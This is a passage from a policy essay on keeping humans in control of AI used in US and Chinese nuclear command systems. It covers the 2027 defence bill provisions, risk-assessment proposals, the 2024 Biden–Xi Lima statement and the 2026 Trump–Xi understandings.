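The language with the best chance of passing is in the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, 2026. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Republican majority accepted the prohibition into the base text, so it has support from both parties. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the last update of Directive 3000.09 and co-wrote the survey experiments on automated nuclear threats, told NOTUS that "Congress could make a difference" with a law placing humans at the centre of decisions about force.

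Much of the draft comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Besides the nuclear ban, the bill proposes a review process, which looks more useful for Wolfsthal's purposes than the ban. Before the Pentagon fielded a system, officials would have to verify that its screens, procedures and training let commanders exercise appropriate judgment. Each approval would last three years, and someone would have to watch for changes in the data or surroundings that could make the system fail.

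A nuclear warning display should go through such a review. Yet the Coons–Reed bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", even though other clauses plainly apply to AI that is not a weapon. Depending on how the Pentagon read that exemption, the software that advises a president might not need a review. The ban also restricts only the defense secretary, so a White House aide could ask a commercial chatbot to summarise the president's options without breaking it.

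Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on June 2, comes closer to addressing Wolfsthal's concern. Its high-consequence category covers any Pentagon use of AI "relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", as well as decision support in time-sensitive operations (U.S. Senate, 2026). Liang reports that the bill would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, which the committee draft does not. But the category is broad enough to include both maintenance software and attack warning, which Wolfsthal would judge separately.

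The House has been more deferential to the Pentagon. Its committee told the department to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the full House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before over the war in Iran, not over AI. The Senate's bill was still the committee draft on October 15, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The nuclear clause would have to pass the Senate and then survive negotiations with the House.

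### Putting a number on the risk

Some critics think that requiring a human in the loop is too weak a standard, even if Congress enacts it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is one of them. In an article for the Arms Control Association, he supports the growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch, but he argues that if AI elsewhere in the system has misled the person in the loop, that person will pass on the AI's mistake.

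In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan propose that governments instead commit to a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. Any change to NC3, with or without AI, would have to keep the total probability below that limit. The risk from a dangerous warning display would count toward the limit, as would the risk from a faulty launch switch. This approach avoids the need to agree on what "meaningful" or "critical" means.

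Civil nuclear regulators already use a method that could show whether a country complies. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, then estimate how often each would occur and how often each safeguard against it would fail. They multiply these estimates to get the probability of each route to disaster, and add up the results to get the total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years. The second type of sensor wrongly confirms it one time in 1,000, the officers on the conference call miss the error one time in 100, and the president then orders a launch one time in ten. The yearly probability of an accidental launch by this route is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in ten million.

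Now suppose that a single AI model merges the data from both sensors. An error in the model could affect both readings at once, so the chance of a wrong confirmation might be one in ten instead of one in 1,000. The total would then rise a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, even though every human is still in the loop. It would rise further if automation bias also made the officers less likely to object. But a model that reduced false alarms without linking the sensors would lower the total, and the same method would show that improvement.

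Nobody knows the actual risk of an accidental launch. The historical record helps very little, because 80 years without one is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 3.7% a year. Engineers can test a sensor thousands of times, but they cannot find out how often a president would believe a false alarm. Governments would also have to decide whether a launch counts as accidental when a president orders it deliberately on the basis of bad information. If it does not, the limit would not cover the danger that Wolfsthal describes. A rival also could not check the calculation without seeing some of a country's most secret systems.

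The method is more convincing for comparing options than for proving that a country's risk is below some tiny limit. An analyst who does not know whether the risk is one in a million or one in a thousand may still be able to show that one design keeps an independent check that another removes.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar. Its workshop report recommends developing metrics to judge AI in NC3 and comparing AI with other ways of giving leaders more time. A fair comparison would include better sensors, more reliable communications and forces that can survive an attack. A separate Federation memo recommends that STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and other offices write a standard framework for assessing the risks. Oversight would be strictest where a failure could directly cause escalation or weaken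 deterrence. Unlike the funding ban in the Block Act, the framework would cover the warning and advice software that most concerns Wolfsthal, but officials would have to choose to adopt it.

Congress has already ordered one review that could have served as a model. The defence act for fiscal 2022 required an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. The Department of Defense promised to commission the study in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, welcomed this "fail-safe review" as protection against false warnings and blunders, and urged other nuclear states to conduct their own. But Congress set the study's terms before generative AI was in wide use, and in September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative again called for fail-safe reviews, this time because of AI.

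## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

The laws and reviews before Congress would bind only the United States. A president could get excellent advice from human advisers and still face a rival whose software had wrongly classified an exercise as an attack. American officials therefore tried to persuade other nuclear powers to make the 2022 promise too.

### From Washington to Lima

The promise began as a minor proposal. Chris McGuire recalled on ChinaTalk that in mid-2021, while at the White House, he suggested that the United States rule out using AI for nuclear decision-making. Defense Department officials found this odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. McGuire thinks the sentence was included in the Nuclear Posture Review partly because officials had bigger concerns. Britain and France adopted their own versions the same year.

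Getting a similar statement from China took longer. Pranay Vaddi, who held much the same White House post under Biden that Wolfsthal had held earlier, says the United States worked on it for a couple of years. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts with laying the groundwork. Brookings convened those meetings with Tsinghua University in Beijing, so it may overstate their effect. But such talks do let specialists try out an idea before their governments have to respond to it.

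The White House disclosed that in the summer of 2024 China was still refusing to commit to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's director of technology, said autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should agree to that.

At a summit in Seoul in September 2024 on the military use of AI, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding text that promised human "control and involvement" in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China attended but did not sign. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Experts told GZERO Media that Beijing had already signalled to the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, though it had avoided saying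 so officially and directly. Its refusal to sign was therefore not a defence of automated launch.

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met for 90 minutes in Lima, Peru, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) calls the agreement a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months.

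Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the statement more modestly, telling reporters it was an important first step by two nuclear powers towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk. Biden had two months left in office, so any further step would be up to Donald Trump.

### What the sentence covers

Vaddi claims even less for the statement, saying, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Each government issued a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and the same sentence appeared in both. Vaddi counts that as a win by the standards of US–Chinese arms control. The shared wording shows that both governments wanted to be seen to hold the same position, but a readout has no legal force and sets up no procedure for complaints.

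Vaddi also calls the sentence much simpler and less expansive than the American one. It covers only the decision, not the steps that inform it or carry it out, so it sets no limit on AI in warning, planning or advice.

McGuire thinks the line belongs there. People sometimes misstate the principle as "no AI in NC3", which McGuire calls "profoundly wrong" because AI will greatly help early warning and detection. Both officials wanted China's signature, but Chhabra's phrase about autonomous systems not "getting near" the decision suggests a wider ban than McGuire's.

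Christopher Ford, who performed the duties of the State Department's under secretary for arms control in 2020, sees a reason not to extend the pledge to AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) argues that an AI tool might let a president under attack change the prepared strikes to spare certain targets, and see roughly how many civilians each alternative would kill. He would judge the tool against what a president can do today in the few minutes available, rather than against what a president could do with many advisers and days to think. This is a good argument for building and testing such a tool, but it does not address Wolfsthal's worry about how the tool would frame the choices.

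Ford also recognises the danger of automation bias. He cites a press account of operators of Project Maven, a Pentagon targeting program, rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." One operator could reportedly sign off on 80 targets an hour with the software, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether Maven's operators are rubber-stamping targets or are simply better at their jobs. The Lima sentence does not help distinguish the two, because neither government defined human control.

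It is also unclear whether the pledge covers every nuclear weapon or only the first. McGuire says a human must make the initial decision, but expects leaders to delegate decisions once nuclear weapons are flying, perhaps to AI. Vaddi imagines a president decades from now approving one broad option, after which autonomous systems already in the region would find and hit their targets without further approval. Ford describes a similar use of AI to hunt down an enemy's remaining nuclear forces during an all-out war. He sees some logic in it, but says it would hardly be consistent with what Biden and Xi said. If Ford is right about what the pledge means, the delegation to AI that McGuire considers possible would break it. The two governments have not said which reading they hold.

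Conventional attacks are a larger gap. Brookings notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions without knowing how many nuclear weapons were already on the island. Soviet submarine commanders nearby had nuclear torpedoes and might have used them in reply. A machine that ordered such air strikes could have started a nuclear war without deciding to use a nuclear weapon. Brookings therefore wants the ban to include conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. Ford worries more about AI in conventional attacks than in nuclear command itself. Software built to win a conventional war might target command posts that also control the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy might then fire its nuclear weapons rather than lose them.

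### Wolfsthal's reading and the Russian exception

In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Wolfsthal writes about "various statements" by the United States, France, Britain and China, without singling out the Lima statement. He takes them as evidence that agreement, and even consensus, is possible. He also says it is not fully clear what "effective control" means, or at what point AI in NC3 would begin to erode it.

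Wolfsthal summarises the four countries' position as keeping humans always in effective control of nuclear weapons. That is broader than the Lima wording, which covers only the decision to use them. A Chinese official could accept that wording and still deny having promised anything about the warning systems or planning software that Wolfsthal cares about.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only these four and Russia as nuclear powers. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, so the principle would still be far from universal even if Russia agreed to it. Wolfsthal sees signs that Russian officials hold similar views, although Russia has not joined any diplomatic initiative to say so.

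Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, complicates that hopeful view. Ford believes Russia still has it in service and calls it a "killer nuclear robot" that would launch without waiting for an officer in a bunker. If Ford is right, Russia would have to alter or switch off a system meant to guarantee retaliation, or it would be violating the Lima pledge from the moment it made it. Russia could make the pledge without changing anything if an officer has to act before Perimeter launches.

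Wolfsthal has served on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, which took up the same subject in January 2026. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, the board warned that depending too heavily on "black-box" systems, whose workings users cannot inspect, could be seriously dangerous even with a human always in the loop. This is close to Wolfsthal's argument, and it concerns a part of the problem that the Lima statement did not address.

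### Checking a promise about software

Wolfsthal and Stephenson ask what methods could verify an international agreement on AI in NC3, but do not propose any. They point out that arms control has historically covered warheads and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, not digital infrastructure. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the code that ranks a president's options, which engineers could change the day after an inspection. Vaddi says that for the pledge to have practical effect, each side would need to understand how the other's military is using AI, which both keep secret.

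The lack of inspection may matter less for launch authority than it seems. A government that secretly automated its launch decision would gain no deterrence, because its enemies would not know about the system. It might still want to be sure of retaliating, but it would itself run all the risk of an accidental launch. Participants in the Federation's workshop asked whether anything China did with AI should change America's choices. On launch authority, it probably should not, because an automated Chinese retaliation system would not make an American one any safer.

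When AI is used for advice and warning, a government might think that faster analysis gave its rival an advantage, and it could copy the rival without anyone outside noticing. According to the workshop summary, China and the United States each already assume the other is pursuing AI for nuclear forces in ways that could harm them. The summary also describes the risk that a state might wrongly believe its rival had connected early warning directly to automatic launch. A believable promise could ease that fear, but the Lima sentence gives neither side much reason to believe the other.

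Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, proposes ways to supply such reasons in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026). The main nuclear powers would begin with a formal, ideally binding commitment to effective human control. Their militaries would then report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. Engineers from each country could also discuss automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

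Regular reports look the most achievable, since a government can describe its testing rules without sharing its software. Outside audits of nuclear command seem very unlikely while the three largest powers cannot agree even to limit their warheads. The workshop's recommendation is less ambitious and probably a better place to start. It calls for dedicated channels in which nuclear powers would first work on shared terms and small confidence-building measures. Agreeing on what "human control" means would at least clarify what counts as a violation.

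### A cheap promise and what followed it

Ford, like AI Frontiers, doubts that leaders would let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons anyway, so he says the statement addressed only "low-hanging fruit". It did not require either country to remove a weapon, cancel a program or admit an inspector.

Even if China gave up nothing by making the promise, it refused for months to do so, probably because it objected to discussing nuclear policy more than to the promise itself. It has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, and McGuire says the Chinese are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy". A joint statement with Washington about nuclear decisions was a small departure from this. If so, its value would depend on whether more talks followed.

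Little came of the statement for most of the next two years. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the nuclear powers had failed to hold sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear systems when they met in Washington that month. Meanwhile, AI was spreading in areas the pledge does not cover. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, though the quotation does not identify any NC3 system.

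The Washington summit produced part of what Kimball wanted. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If one side's software raised a false alarm, a leader could use a crisis line to ask the other side about it. None of these measures deals specifically with AI in nuclear command.

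Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken at face value, this is broader than the Lima statement, because major military actions include both nuclear strikes and conventional attacks on nuclear missiles, the case Brookings wanted to add.

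The new understanding is weaker in another respect, because Bessent said humans should be "involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. There is also less evidence for it. In 2024 both governments published the same sentence, whereas this version comes from an American official's television interview. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it reports no agreement on the military use of AI. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons in connection with AI, so they do not clearly reaffirm the Lima pledge. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

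On the same day in Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a summit, which was an obvious chance to bring Russia into the pledge. The resulting declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gives no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

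Still, China has now agreed in principle to discuss nuclear risks with both of the larger nuclear powers, something it had long avoided. Those talks could cover AI in warning and decision support, and American negotiators could start from the sentence China agreed to in Lima. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
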